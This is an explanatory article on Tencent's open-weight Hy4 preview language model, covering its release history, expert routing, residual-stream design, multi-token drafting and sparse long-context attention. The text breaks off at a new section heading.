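# Tencent's Hy4 preview: an open-weight AI model for coding, research and financial analysis

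## What Tencent released and how it came about

Hy4 preview is a large language model from the Chinese internet company Tencent. On Friday 28 August 2026, Tencent put the trained model online for anyone to download. It also added the model to its own products, including the coding assistant CodeBuddy, the office assistant WorkBuddy, the chatbot Yuanbao and the knowledge-base app ima. In its launch statement, Tencent presented the model as a tool for coding, office tasks, financial analysis, game development and scientific research. Developers who did not want to run the model themselves could rent access through Tencent's cloud platform, TokenHub, or through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

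Tencent published Hy4 preview before finishing the model, with faults it already knew about, and released the finished Hy4 on 4 November. The two models are the same size but have different capabilities, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Basic concepts

Hy4 preview has 770 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts to shape the model's behaviour. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters belong to sub-networks called experts and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. As a result, the model uses about 49 billion parameters at any one step. The memory it needs depends mostly on the total number of parameters, while the computation for each step depends mostly on the number in use.

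The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is often a word or part of a word. Hy4 preview has a fixed vocabulary of 120,832 tokens. The model writes by choosing one token at a time based on the preceding text, up to a limit called the context window. Hy4 preview's limit is about one million tokens, enough for several novels or a large collection of source code.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. The resulting "base model" knows a lot but follows requests poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly through worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever led to good results. For an earlier model, Hy3 preview, Tencent published both the base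 model and the assistant. Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the model card (the documentation page that accompanies the files), lists only the assistant for download, in a standard version and a compressed one, so researchers who want to do their own post-training from scratch have less to work with than they had in April.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which tends to help with mathematics and programming but takes time and costs more for users who pay by the token. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, independent software developer Willison (2026) looked at the template that formats requests to the model and found two settings, "high" and "no_think". Hy4 preview reasons by default. Its predecessor, Hy3, also had a low setting and answered directly by default. This is part of why someone who switches from Hy3 to Hy4 preview without changing the settings will get slower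 answers.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, it may open a file, run a command, read the result and decide what to try next. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands, returns the results and limits what the agent may do. CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy are both harnesses. An agent's score reflects the model and the harness together, though the harness may make little difference in a given case. On one coding benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), Tencent found that Hy3's accuracy varied by no more than 4% between harnesses such as CodeBuddy, Cline and KiloCode.

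Hy4 preview is an open-weight model, though Tencent calls it "open source". Anyone can download, run and modify its parameters under a licence that allows commercial use, and Tencent provides instructions for running the model and fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own data). A fully open-source release would also include the training data and the code for the original training run, but neither is on Tencent's list of published material. Outsiders can therefore test the model and examine its internals, but they cannot rebuild it or check whether questions from public benchmarks were in its training data, which affects how much weight its scores deserve.

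### Tencent rebuilds its AI team

Tencent, based in Shenzhen, is best known for the messaging app WeChat and for video games. Its Tencent Hy team develops its language models, which were long called Hunyuan and are now called Hy. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, described the company as "seen as trailing some Chinese AI developers" in its report on the August release, *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026). Until the spring of 2026, Tencent's flagship chatbot, Yuanbao, ran mainly on a model from its competitor DeepSeek.

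On 17 December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. He was 28 when Caixin Global profiled him the next month in *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). As chief scientist he reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. He also runs the departments for large language models and AI infrastructure, and in that role reports to Lu Shan, head of the engineering group. The appointment was part of a wider reorganisation in which Tencent set up separate units for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025).

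Yao had mostly researched agents. He is known for ReAct (2022), a method in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, and Tree of Thoughts (2023), in which it explores several lines of reasoning before settling on one. He also worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix real software bugs. The models Tencent has released since he arrived also lean towards coding and long tasks with tools. A second researcher from OpenAI, Tian Yonglong, followed him to Tencent to work on models that handle images as well as text. The only evidence for that hire is one unnamed source cited in Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*.

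Under Yao, the team rebuilt its systems for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Tencent (2026) dated this work to February when it announced Hy3 preview, while Tencent (2026) put the start in late January in its July announcement of Hy3. Both dates are only weeks after the reorganisation. Tencent had three aims: to build models with broad abilities instead of a few strong ones, to evaluate them beyond the standard benchmarks, and to lower costs by designing the model together with the software that runs it.

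Hy3 preview, released on 23 April 2026, was the first model from the new systems. It had 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and a context window of 256,000 tokens. Tencent announced that Yuanbao would switch its main model from DeepSeek to Hy3 preview, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026). This committed Tencent to its own model, since a weak one would now hurt its most visible AI product. The finished Hy3 followed on 6 July. Hy4 preview came 53 days later, with about 2.6 times as many parameters and a context window about four times as long.

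### Preview first, then the finished model

Tencent has now twice released a model early, gathered complaints from users and its own product teams, then trained the model further and released it again without the word "preview". Yao explained the April release by saying that feedback from users and developers would help the team improve the model before its official launch. Tencent put it more bluntly in the Hy4 preview model card: "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks".

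With Hy3, for example, the team collected feedback from more than 50 products after the preview and listed the model's faults. The model sometimes garbled its tool calls or ignored the required output format. It also hallucinated, meaning that it made false or unsupported statements. In long conversations, it lost track of what the user wanted or dropped conditions set earlier. Tencent kept the model the same size and worked on post-training, with better data and more reinforcement learning. In Tencent's internal tests, the hallucination rate then fell from 12.5% to 5.4%, and the rate of problems in multi-turn conversations fell from 17.4% to 7.9%.

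These are substantial improvements if they hold outside Tencent's own tests. The early release's contribution is harder to judge, because the two releases were 74 days apart and that much further post-training would probably have improved the model anyway. Tencent has not published a comparison that separates the effect of the complaints from that of the extra training.

When Tencent released Hy4 preview, it warned that the model reasons for longer than necessary on complex tasks and tends to check its own work too many times. It also said that both pre-training and post-training could be improved. Releasing a preview with known faults means that users pay for the wasted reasoning, and that whatever they build on the preview soon relies on an outdated model. The finished Hy4 arrived 68 days later.

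### Hy4 and Hy4 flash

In late October, Dowson Tong, a senior executive vice president at Tencent, said the company would soon release two more models, both able to understand images, according to TechNode's *Tencent says upcoming Hy4 and Hy4 flash models will support visual understanding* (2026). Hy4 preview accepted only text.

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November. It can analyse images and charts and solve mathematical problems that include pictures. It can also operate a computer through windows and buttons as well as typed commands, and Tencent trained it specifically on professional software, including the 3D graphics program Blender and computer-aided design programs. The number of parameters stayed at 770 billion, with 49 billion active, but Dotson (2026) reported in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* that Tencent said it had substantially scaled up both pre-training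 and post-training. The change from Hy4 preview to Hy4 therefore appears larger than the change from Hy3 preview to Hy3, which is a good reason to keep results for Hy4 preview and Hy4 separate.

When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to release the weights "in the coming days", along with system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and risks. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent published the weights and a safety evaluation card on Friday 20 November. Until then, people could use Hy4 through Tencent's products and hosted services but could not download it.

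Hy4 flash is a smaller, cheaper model for everyday work such as research, documents and spreadsheets. It has about 224 billion parameters, of which around 12 billion are active, and it accepts text and images. TechNode reported in *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) that Tencent launched the model on Monday 16 November and released its weights two days later. This made the smaller model available for download before the flagship. The release included a base model, which Hy4 preview had lacked.

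### The Chinese open-weight models of summer 2026

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had all released large models in the months before Hy4 preview. IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026), an analyst's review, gathered the figures for these rivals given below from model pages and press reports. The figures are second-hand and incomplete, and developers do not all count parameters in the same way.

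| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Mid-July |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion, going by the name of the open version | By early September |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 24 April |
| Hy4 preview | Tencent | 770 billion | 49 billion | 28 August |
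| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | About 753 billion | No confirmed figure | 14 August; weights about two weeks later |

Hy4 preview is among the smallest models in this group by total parameters, with just over a quarter as many as Kimi K3. It matches DeepSeek V4 Pro in active parameters, although that model is twice as large overall. For its own blind comparison, Tencent chose GLM-5.3, which is about the same size as Hy4 preview, and the much larger Kimi K3.

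Most of the evidence about Hy4 preview and Hy4 comes from Tencent. The company wrote the published files, but anyone can open them to check the model's design and licence terms. Benchmark scores come from both Tencent and outside testers. Tencent organised the blind ratings, in which experts judged answers without knowing which model produced them. All 163 experts who rated Hy4 preview on engineering tasks worked for Tencent, but 153 of the 213 finance professionals who rated Hy4 came from other institutions. Evidence from real use includes Tencent's figures for its own products and independent developers' experience. Tencent also produced the safety documents and the research demonstrations, including those in which the models helped with their own development.

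## How the model is built: experts, layers and training

Tencent published no technical report with Hy4 preview. The model card links to two papers, *IndexCache* and *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which describe techniques the model borrows but not the model itself. Outsiders can still reconstruct most of the design from the specifications in the card and the code that runs the model. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has its own version of that code, which includes several details missing from the card. These details are for the preview, not the finished Hy4.

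### A token's path through the layers

The model first looks up each token in a table, which gives a list of 6,144 numbers that represents the token inside the network. The model's 78 layers then adjust these numbers in turn. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

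The first layer has an ordinary, or "dense", feed-forward block, in which every token uses all the weights. Each of the other 77 layers replaces this block with 256 routed experts and one shared expert. A small component called the router picks eight routed experts for each token, while the shared expert processes every token. The dense block has an inner width of 18,432, nine times the 2,048 of a single expert, so a token gets about the same amount of feed-forward computation in every layer.

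Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and this determines which tokens go to which experts. Nobody assigns an expert a subject such as law or chemistry, as the name might suggest. Each layer has its own set of experts, so the model has 19,712 routed experts in all. Within one layer, there are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 256.

### How the router chooses

Call the 6,144 numbers that reach the router x. For each expert i, the router has its own list of 6,144 weights, wᵢ, which it uses to compute a score:

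sᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means that the router multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Each expert's score is independent of the others. Many other mixture-of-experts models use a function called softmax, which makes all the scores add up to 1, so a higher score for one expert lowers the others.

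The router next adds a bias, bᵢ, to each score and selects the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. The bias spreads tokens more evenly across the experts. Without it, a few experts could receive most of the tokens, which would overload the chips that hold them and leave the other experts poorly trained. In the usual method, training raises an expert's bias when the expert receives too few tokens and lowers it when the expert receives too many. vLLM's code puts all 256 experts in a single group, so the router compares them all directly, whereas some models sort experts into groups and choose among the groups first.

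The bias affects only the selection. To combine the outputs of the chosen experts, the router goes back to the original scores:

gᵢ = λ × sᵢ / (the sum of the eight chosen scores)

y = E₀(x) + the sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the eight chosen experts

Here E₀ is the shared expert, Eᵢ is a routed expert, and y is the output of the whole block. If the eight scores add up to 4, an expert with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2 when λ is 1. The model's configuration file sets λ and whether the scores are divided by their sum. That division is on by default in the earlier Hy3, according to vLLM's documentation, and the formula above includes it on the assumption that Hy4 preview has the same default.

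Hy3 also used eight experts per token, but from a pool of 192, compared with 256 in Hy4 preview. Hy3's experts were also narrower, with an inner width of 1,536. Hy4 preview uses a slightly smaller share of its parameters at each step, 6.4% compared with 7.1% for Hy3.

### Where the 770 billion parameters are

Each expert consists of three matrices, or grids of weights. Two of them each turn the 6,144 incoming numbers into 2,048. The expert passes one of these results through a smooth switching function, multiplies it by the other, and uses the third matrix to turn the product back into 6,144 numbers. That gives the size of one expert, of all the routed experts, and of the nine experts per layer that process a token:

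3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million

256 × 77 × 37.7 million = 744 billion

9 × 77 × 37.7 million = 26 billion

Routed experts therefore make up 96.6% of the model's weights by this calculation. The developer qtum, who converted the model to smaller formats, gives 96.5% in *Hy4-preview-GGUF*.

Everything else accounts for about 26 billion of the total parameters and about 23 billion of the active ones. Tencent's specifications also give the sizes of several smaller parts. Tencent does not publish a figure for attention, so the one in this table is inferred by subtracting all the other parts from the published totals.

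| Part of the model | All parameters | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 744.1 billion | 23.3 billion |
| Shared experts | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Dense block in the first layer | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Tables for reading and writing tokens | 1.5 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Routers and residual-stream gates | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Attention (inferred by subtraction) | About 21 billion | About 22 billion |
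| Published total | 770 billion | 49 billion |

Every token uses all the attention weights, so the two attention figures should be the same. The difference between them is small enough to come from rounding in Tencent's totals, which suggests the calculation has not missed anything large. Attention makes up less than 3% of the model but over 40% of the weights that process each token. Adding experts would increase the storage the model needs but add little computation per token, whereas enlarging the attention blocks would increase the computation for every token.

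### Four residual streams

In an ordinary language model, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

x′ = x + F(x)

F is the attention or feed-forward block, and the running total x is called the residual stream. Because a block only adds to the stream, information from early layers can reach the last ones, and training corrections can pass back the same way. This simple addition has been standard for about a decade.

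Hyper-Connections replace the single stream with several. With four streams, x₁ to x₄, each block reads a weighted sum of them:

h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄

It then processes h and updates each stream i:

xᵢ′ = mᵢ₁x₁ + mᵢ₂x₂ + mᵢ₃x₃ + mᵢ₄x₄ + pᵢF(h)

The four a values set how much the block reads from each stream, and the four p values set how much it writes to each. The 16 m values mix the streams. This design gives the network more room to carry information between layers, but the mixing can make training unstable. Hy4 preview has 156 blocks, two in each layer. If each block amplified the signal by 5%, the signal would grow about 2,000-fold by the end.

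DeepSeek addressed this with manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections, or mHC, which requires the m values to be non-negative and every row and column of the mixing matrix to sum to 1. Each stream is then a weighted average of the four streams, so its values cannot grow out of control. DeepSeek released the method on 31 December 2025 with experiments on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and later used it with four streams in DeepSeek V4, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka.

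Tencent removed the mixing altogether. In its "identity" Hyper-Connections, or iHC, the mixing matrix is fixed as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each stream keeps its contents, and the update becomes:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + pᵢF(h)

vLLM's code contains exactly this formula, although its developers expand the "i" as "independent". The streams can still exchange information, because every block reads from all four and writes to all four. The code computes the four reading weights and four writing weights afresh for each token, using the current contents of all the streams. DeepSeek V4 needs 24 such numbers for each block, as NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* sets out: the same eight plus the 16 for mixing.

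With the starting values in vLLM's code, iHC works almost exactly like an ordinary residual network. The model first copies the token's numbers into all four streams. Each block initially reads a quarter of each stream, which adds up to the original numbers, and adds its full output to every stream. If Tencent began training from these values, the streams became different only as training adjusted the values. At the end of the model, vLLM's code merges the four streams into one before the model scores the next token.

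The case for dropping the mixing comes partly from an article summarised in Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Identity Constraint Beats DeepSeek mHC After 150B Tokens*. Its experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. The identity version did best, followed by mHC and then several variants of mHC. According to the article, this is because mHC learns to mix very little at each step, with about 0.96 on the diagonal of the matrix and 0.01 elsewhere, but the small amounts accumulate. For example, applying a matrix with 0.97 on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere once hardly changes the streams, but after 156 applications every entry of the combined matrix is about 0.25, and the initial differences between the streams have been averaged away.

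That argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that mixing hurts a model as large as Hy4 preview. The summary ranks the methods without giving their scores and covers only small models without experts. Later blocks can also write new differences into the streams, so averaging the old contents may do little harm. On the model's Hugging Face page, in *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m*, a thread about whether mHC needs its "m", gl12b asked why Tencent had chosen iHC when GLM-5.3 Flash used mHC. Someone apparently from the Hy team replied that the two had performed about equally well and been about equally stable in comparisons at several model sizes, and that the team chose iHC because it was simpler and lighter. The reply included no figures, but similar results would be enough reason to choose the simpler method.

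### Guessing several tokens ahead

A language model normally runs through all its layers once for every token it writes. Much of the time is spent moving weights from memory to the processors, which could do more calculations while they wait. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model accepts the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. With the standard acceptance rule, this changes the model's speed but not the probabilities of its answers.

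Hy4 preview includes a drafting component, an extra layer for multi-token prediction (MTP). With MTP, the network is trained to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one. Developers can discard the extra layer after training or, as Raschka notes, keep it for drafting. Most open-weight models come without such a layer, according to Red Hat (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Multi-token prediction* explains that the layer's guesses can agree with the main model more often than a separate drafting model's because the layer works from the main model's internal representation of the text.

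Tencent says the layer has 10 billion parameters, with 0.7 billion active, in addition to the main model's 770 billion. Those figures are consistent with a complete mixture-of-experts layer like the 77 in the main model. AngelSpec's *MTP*, the documentation for a tool that trains such layers, describes the same general design. The layer combines the latest token with the main model's last internal state, then passes the result through attention and experts. In Hy4 preview, 257 experts would account for 9.7 billion parameters, and attention and the combining step would account for most of the rest.

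Tencent recommends drafting three tokens at a time. Suppose that each draft has an 80% chance of being accepted if the ones before it were. The main model then accepts the first draft 80% of the time, the first two 64% of the time, and all three 51% of the time. Including the token that the main model adds itself, the average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95

Drafting takes little compute because running the extra layer three times uses about 2.1 billion active parameters, or 4% of the 49 billion the main model uses in one pass. If the main model could check the drafts in the time it takes to write one token, it would write about 2.8 times as fast as it does without drafts.

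That is an optimistic assumption for a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens use different experts. A pass with three drafts processes four tokens. If the experts were chosen at random, the four tokens would use about 30 routed experts in each layer instead of eight, and the chips would have to read about 114 billion weights instead of 49 billion. For a single user, that would cancel most of the gain. When many people use the model at once, their tokens already use nearly all the experts, so the drafts add little reading and the speed-up can approach the higher figure, provided the chips have computing power to spare.

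| Assumed chance of accepting each draft | Average tokens per pass | Speed-up if checking is free | Speed-up for one user with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.18 | 2.1 times | 0.9 times (slower) |
| 80% | 2.95 | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 3.44 | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since neighbouring tokens tend to share some experts, but assuming a constant acceptance rate is probably too optimistic. DeepSeek-V3's training design has a separate module for each future position, while Hy4 preview runs a single layer three times, building on its own earlier guesses, so errors become more likely with each step. Neither Tencent's model card nor vLLM's *Hy4-preview Usage Guide* gives a measured acceptance rate, so users would have to test whether three drafts are worthwhile for their own work. Predictable text such as boilerplate code should benefit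 more than unusual prose.

### What Tencent has disclosed about training

The published weights show the model's structure but very little about how Tencent trained it. Compared with Hy3, Tencent enlarged the model and its context window, used more training data, improved pre-training and ran what it calls a "substantially larger" post-training stage. Tencent calls the result its biggest gain yet between generations. Because it made these changes together and has not published experiments that isolate each one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the larger network and how much from the data or post-training.

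The most specific information is about the training data for professional work. Software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts at Tencent helped build it around tasks from their own jobs. The team also developed the model alongside CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy so that it would work well in the products where people would use it. Training on employees' tasks is sensible for a work assistant, because public text contains many finished spreadsheets and programs but few records of how someone produced them. But it may also fit the model to Tencent's habits, and the Tencent employees who rated its engineering work may have preferred the style their colleagues had taught it.

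The role of the security experts is unclear. Tencent's model card describes improvements in the other fields, but not in security. Tencent does not explain whether the security data taught the model to find weaknesses in software, to repair them, to refuse dangerous requests, or some combination. Each possibility would have different consequences for a model that anyone can download and modify.

Tencent's launch statement adds that Hy4 preview itself helped to optimise training methods and data strategies. Neither the statement nor the model card discloses:

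- the number of training tokens, or the sources and languages of the text
- how much of the data came from other AI models
- the type and number of chips, the length of the training run, or its cost
- the reinforcement-learning method and the rewards it used

Tencent has not published the number of training tokens, so the computing power used to train Hy4 preview cannot be usefully estimated either. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Hy4 preview, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, before counting post-training or the extra work of attention over long texts. The European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hy4 preview would have crossed that threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, a plausible amount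 for a model of its size.

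## How the model handles a million tokens

Hy4 preview's context window is 1,048,576 tokens, and ordinary attention needs enormous amounts of computation and memory at that length. Tencent reduced both with two techniques from DeepSeek, which compress what the model stores about earlier tokens and limit how many of them it attends to. A third technique, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu, reduces the computation needed to choose those tokens.

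### Why long texts are expensive

Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Suppose a program sets a variable called "timeout" in its first file and uses it again 300 pages later. The model needs the value from the first mention to predict what follows the second.

Each attention block in Hy4 preview has 64 heads, which work in parallel and can pick up different kinds of connection. A head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query, q, with the key kₛ of each token s up to that point, then uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

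zₛ = q · kₛ / √d

aₛ = exp(zₛ) / (the sum of exp(z) over all the tokens so far)

output = the sum of aₛ × vₛ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing as the lists get longer. The weights add up to 1, and the exponential function makes each one positive and gives most of the total to the best matches.

A head compares every token with all those before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about half a million comparisons per head, while a full window takes 550 billion. Hy4 preview has 4,992 heads across its 78 layers, so reading a full window with ordinary attention would take about 2.7 quadrillion comparisons.

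### What the model stores

The software that runs a language model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. This store, the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. If each of the 64 heads stored its own key and value, each with 128 numbers (a common size), every token would take up 16,384 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, the cache for a full context window would take up 2.7 terabytes across all layers.

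Hy4 preview instead uses multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek method that stores a single list of 512 numbers per token in each layer. Each head has its own weights for turning that list into a key and a value. To avoid doing this for every stored token, it can apply the equivalent multiplication to its query and compare the result with the 512 numbers directly.

The 512 numbers represent a token's content. A separate, shorter list represents its position, and the score adds the two comparisons together, as *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) sets out for DeepSeek's version:

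zₛ = λ × (q_content · cₛ + q_position · pₛ)

Here cₛ is the content list, pₛ is the position list and λ is a fixed scaling factor. Tencent gives the length of the content list in its specifications but not that of the position list. It is probably 64, since vLLM's code for Hy4 preview uses DeepSeek's cache layout, which has room for exactly 64 position numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for a full window is then:

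(512 + 64) × 2 bytes × 78 layers × 1,048,576 tokens = 94 gigabytes

An 8-bit format reduces this further. In DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it uses 656 bytes per token in each layer (vLLM, 2025): 512 for the content, 16 for scaling factors and 128 for the position numbers, which stay at 16 bits for accuracy. With that format, a full window takes 54 gigabytes. Both figures are for one conversation and exclude the memory for the model's weights.

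Compression makes the cache manageable, but each head would still have to compare every new token with up to a million stored ones.

### Choosing 2,048 tokens

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, adds a small component called the lightning indexer. It gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the main attention then uses only the tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as:

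I(t, s) = the sum over all indexer heads j of w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The indexer's queries q and keys k are separate from those of the main attention. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a poor match in one head cannot cancel a good match in another. The weights w, which the indexer computes from the current token, set how much each head counts. For example, if two heads have weights 0.5 and 2, a token whose comparisons come to 3 and −4 scores 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5.

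Hy4 preview's indexer has 32 heads, each using lists of 128 numbers. All 32 share one key per token, so the indexer stores only 128 numbers for each token. It passes the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens to the main attention, whose 64 heads all use the same selection. The indexer makes a new selection for every token the model reads or writes.

In a full window, the 2,048 selected tokens are one in every 512. That would be about 1,500 words of English prose, though the tokens can come from anywhere in the text. If the text so far has fewer than 2,048 tokens, the model uses all of them, so sparse attention makes no difference to short exchanges.

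An indexer has to learn which tokens the main attention would have used. DeepSeek started with a finished model that used full attention and added indexers to it. It first trained only the indexers on 2.1 billion tokens to match the pattern of the main attention. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to attending only to the selected tokens. Tencent has not disclosed how it trained its own indexers, or whether Hy4 preview ever used full attention.

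DeepSeek's converted model performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long tasks. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents. This is good evidence that selection can work, but DeepSeek trained on sequences of 128,000 tokens, where the 2,048 selected tokens are about 1.6% of the text. Hy4 preview selects the same number of tokens from a text eight times as long.

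### Letting a head contribute less

When attention weights must add up to 1, a head takes in information from the selected tokens even if none of them is useful. Hy4 preview has two ways to avoid this.

One is an attention sink, an extra learned number b for each head. vLLM's code adds it to the bottom of the fraction:

aₛ = exp(zₛ) / (exp(b) + the sum of exp(z) over the selected tokens)

The weights now add up to less than 1. If the selected tokens' exponentials sum to 4 and exp(b) is 12, the head's output shrinks to a quarter of what it would be without the sink. The sink has little effect when the matches are strong, because the tokens' exponentials then sum to much more than exp(b).

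The other is the gate in what Tencent calls "Gated DSA". Tencent's model card names the gate without giving its formula, though qtum, who converted the weights, places it on the attention output. The general form, which *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) takes from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, is:

y′ = y × σ(Wx)

Here y is the result to adjust, x is the signal that controls the gate and W is a grid of trained weights. The sigmoid function σ, which the router also uses, gives each number in y its own multiplier between 0 and 1. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the average multiplier was about 0.12, so the gates greatly reduced most of the values they received. Gating also allowed faster training without instability, and the share of attention on the first token of the text fell from 47% to under 5%. Attention heads often put their weight on that token when they find nothing relevant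 elsewhere, but a gate can shrink a head's output instead. Hy4 preview's gate may behave differently, especially because the model also has a sink that does a similar job.

### The indexer still reads everything

Selection limits the computation in the main attention, but the indexer still has to score every earlier token before discarding any, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. Each comparison takes little computation because the indexer is small and can use 8-bit arithmetic, but a million tokens require a great many comparisons.

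The table estimates the number of multiplications needed to write one token at the end of a full window. It counts one multiplication for each active weight and assumes that attention works directly on the compressed lists. qtum found that only 21 of Hy4 preview's 78 layers have their own indexer, so the model corresponds to the last column.

| Billions of multiplications | Full attention | Sparse attention, 78 indexers | Sparse attention, 21 indexers |
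|---|---|---|---|
| Main attention | 5,695 | 11 | 11 |
| Indexers' scoring | 0 | 335 | 90 |
| Model's active weights | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 5,744 | 395 | 150 |

If every layer had an indexer, choosing the tokens would take 30 times as many multiplications as attending to them. The difference in time would be smaller because the indexers use 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, once the main attention is sparse, the indexers are the obvious place to reduce computation further.

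### Reusing a selection in several layers

Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that adjacent layers of a 30-billion-parameter model had 70% to 100% of their selected tokens in common. Their method divides the layers into "full" layers, which run an indexer, and "shared" layers, which reuse the selection from the nearest full layer before them. A shared layer still computes its own attention weights, so it can use the same 2,048 tokens differently.

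They tested two ways to set this up. The first needs no training. A search program starts with an indexer in every layer and measures how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions on a fixed sample of text. It drops the indexer whose removal does the least harm, then repeats until it reaches the target number. The second trains each remaining indexer to match the average attention pattern of all the layers it serves.

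Most of the experiments used that 30-billion-parameter model, which the researchers made by adding DSA to Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash. On NVIDIA H100 chips, keeping only a quarter of the indexers cut the time to read a 200,000-token input from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and raised writing speed from 58 to 86 tokens per second. The gains were smaller with 10,000 tokens, where reading time fell from 0.57 to 0.45 seconds and writing speed rose from 73.5 to 91 tokens per second.

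Accuracy depended heavily on which indexers they kept. These are the average scores without retraining, on five tests with long texts and four of general ability and reasoning:

| Indexers kept | How the layers were chosen | Long texts | General and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 50.2 | 74.6 |
| Half | Evenly spaced | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Half | Search | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| A quarter | Evenly spaced | 43.0 | 73.8 |
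| A quarter | Search | 49.9 | 74.9 |
| An eighth | Evenly spaced | 35.3 | 70.0 |
| An eighth | Search | 46.1 | 73.7 |

Training for reuse made it much less important which layers kept their indexers. A separately trained model with a quarter of its indexers, evenly spaced, scored an average of 50.6 on long texts, compared with 51.0 for a version with all of them.

The researchers also tried the search method on Zhipu's GLM-5, which is close to Hy4 preview in size, with 744 billion parameters and 40 billion active. Keeping a quarter of the indexers lowered its long-text average only from 78.4 to 78.0. When the retained indexers were in evenly spaced layers instead, the average fell to 72.7. Most of that loss came from GraphWalks, a test in which the model follows links through a long list of connections, where the score fell from 92.7 to 74.9. The researchers call the GLM-5 results preliminary,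 and six of the eight were working or interning at Zhipu.

The later paper *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) supports this with tests on DeepSeek-V3.2. Keeping a quarter of the indexers lowered scores on three long-text benchmarks by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6 points, all within the margin of error. Keeping only one in 32 lowered the score on the hardest of them, LongBench v2, by 29.8 points, though extra training reduced that loss to 5.2.

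Hy4 preview keeps 27% of its indexers, close to the level that worked well in these experiments. A strict pattern of one layer in four would leave it with 20 indexers, not 21, so Tencent must have departed from that pattern at least slightly. Reuse is part of Hy4 preview's published design, whereas operators of DeepSeek-V3.2 can choose to turn it on, according to vLLM's *IndexCache* documentation. Tencent's model card doesn't explain how the company chose which layers keep an indexer or whether it trained each indexer to serve several layers. Those decisions could matter a lot, judging by the results with evenly spaced indexers.

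Reuse also saves some memory, because shared layers don't need to store indexer keys. In vLLM's 8-bit format, a full window of these keys takes about 3 gigabytes for 21 indexers, compared with about 11 gigabytes for 78.

### When the selection misses something

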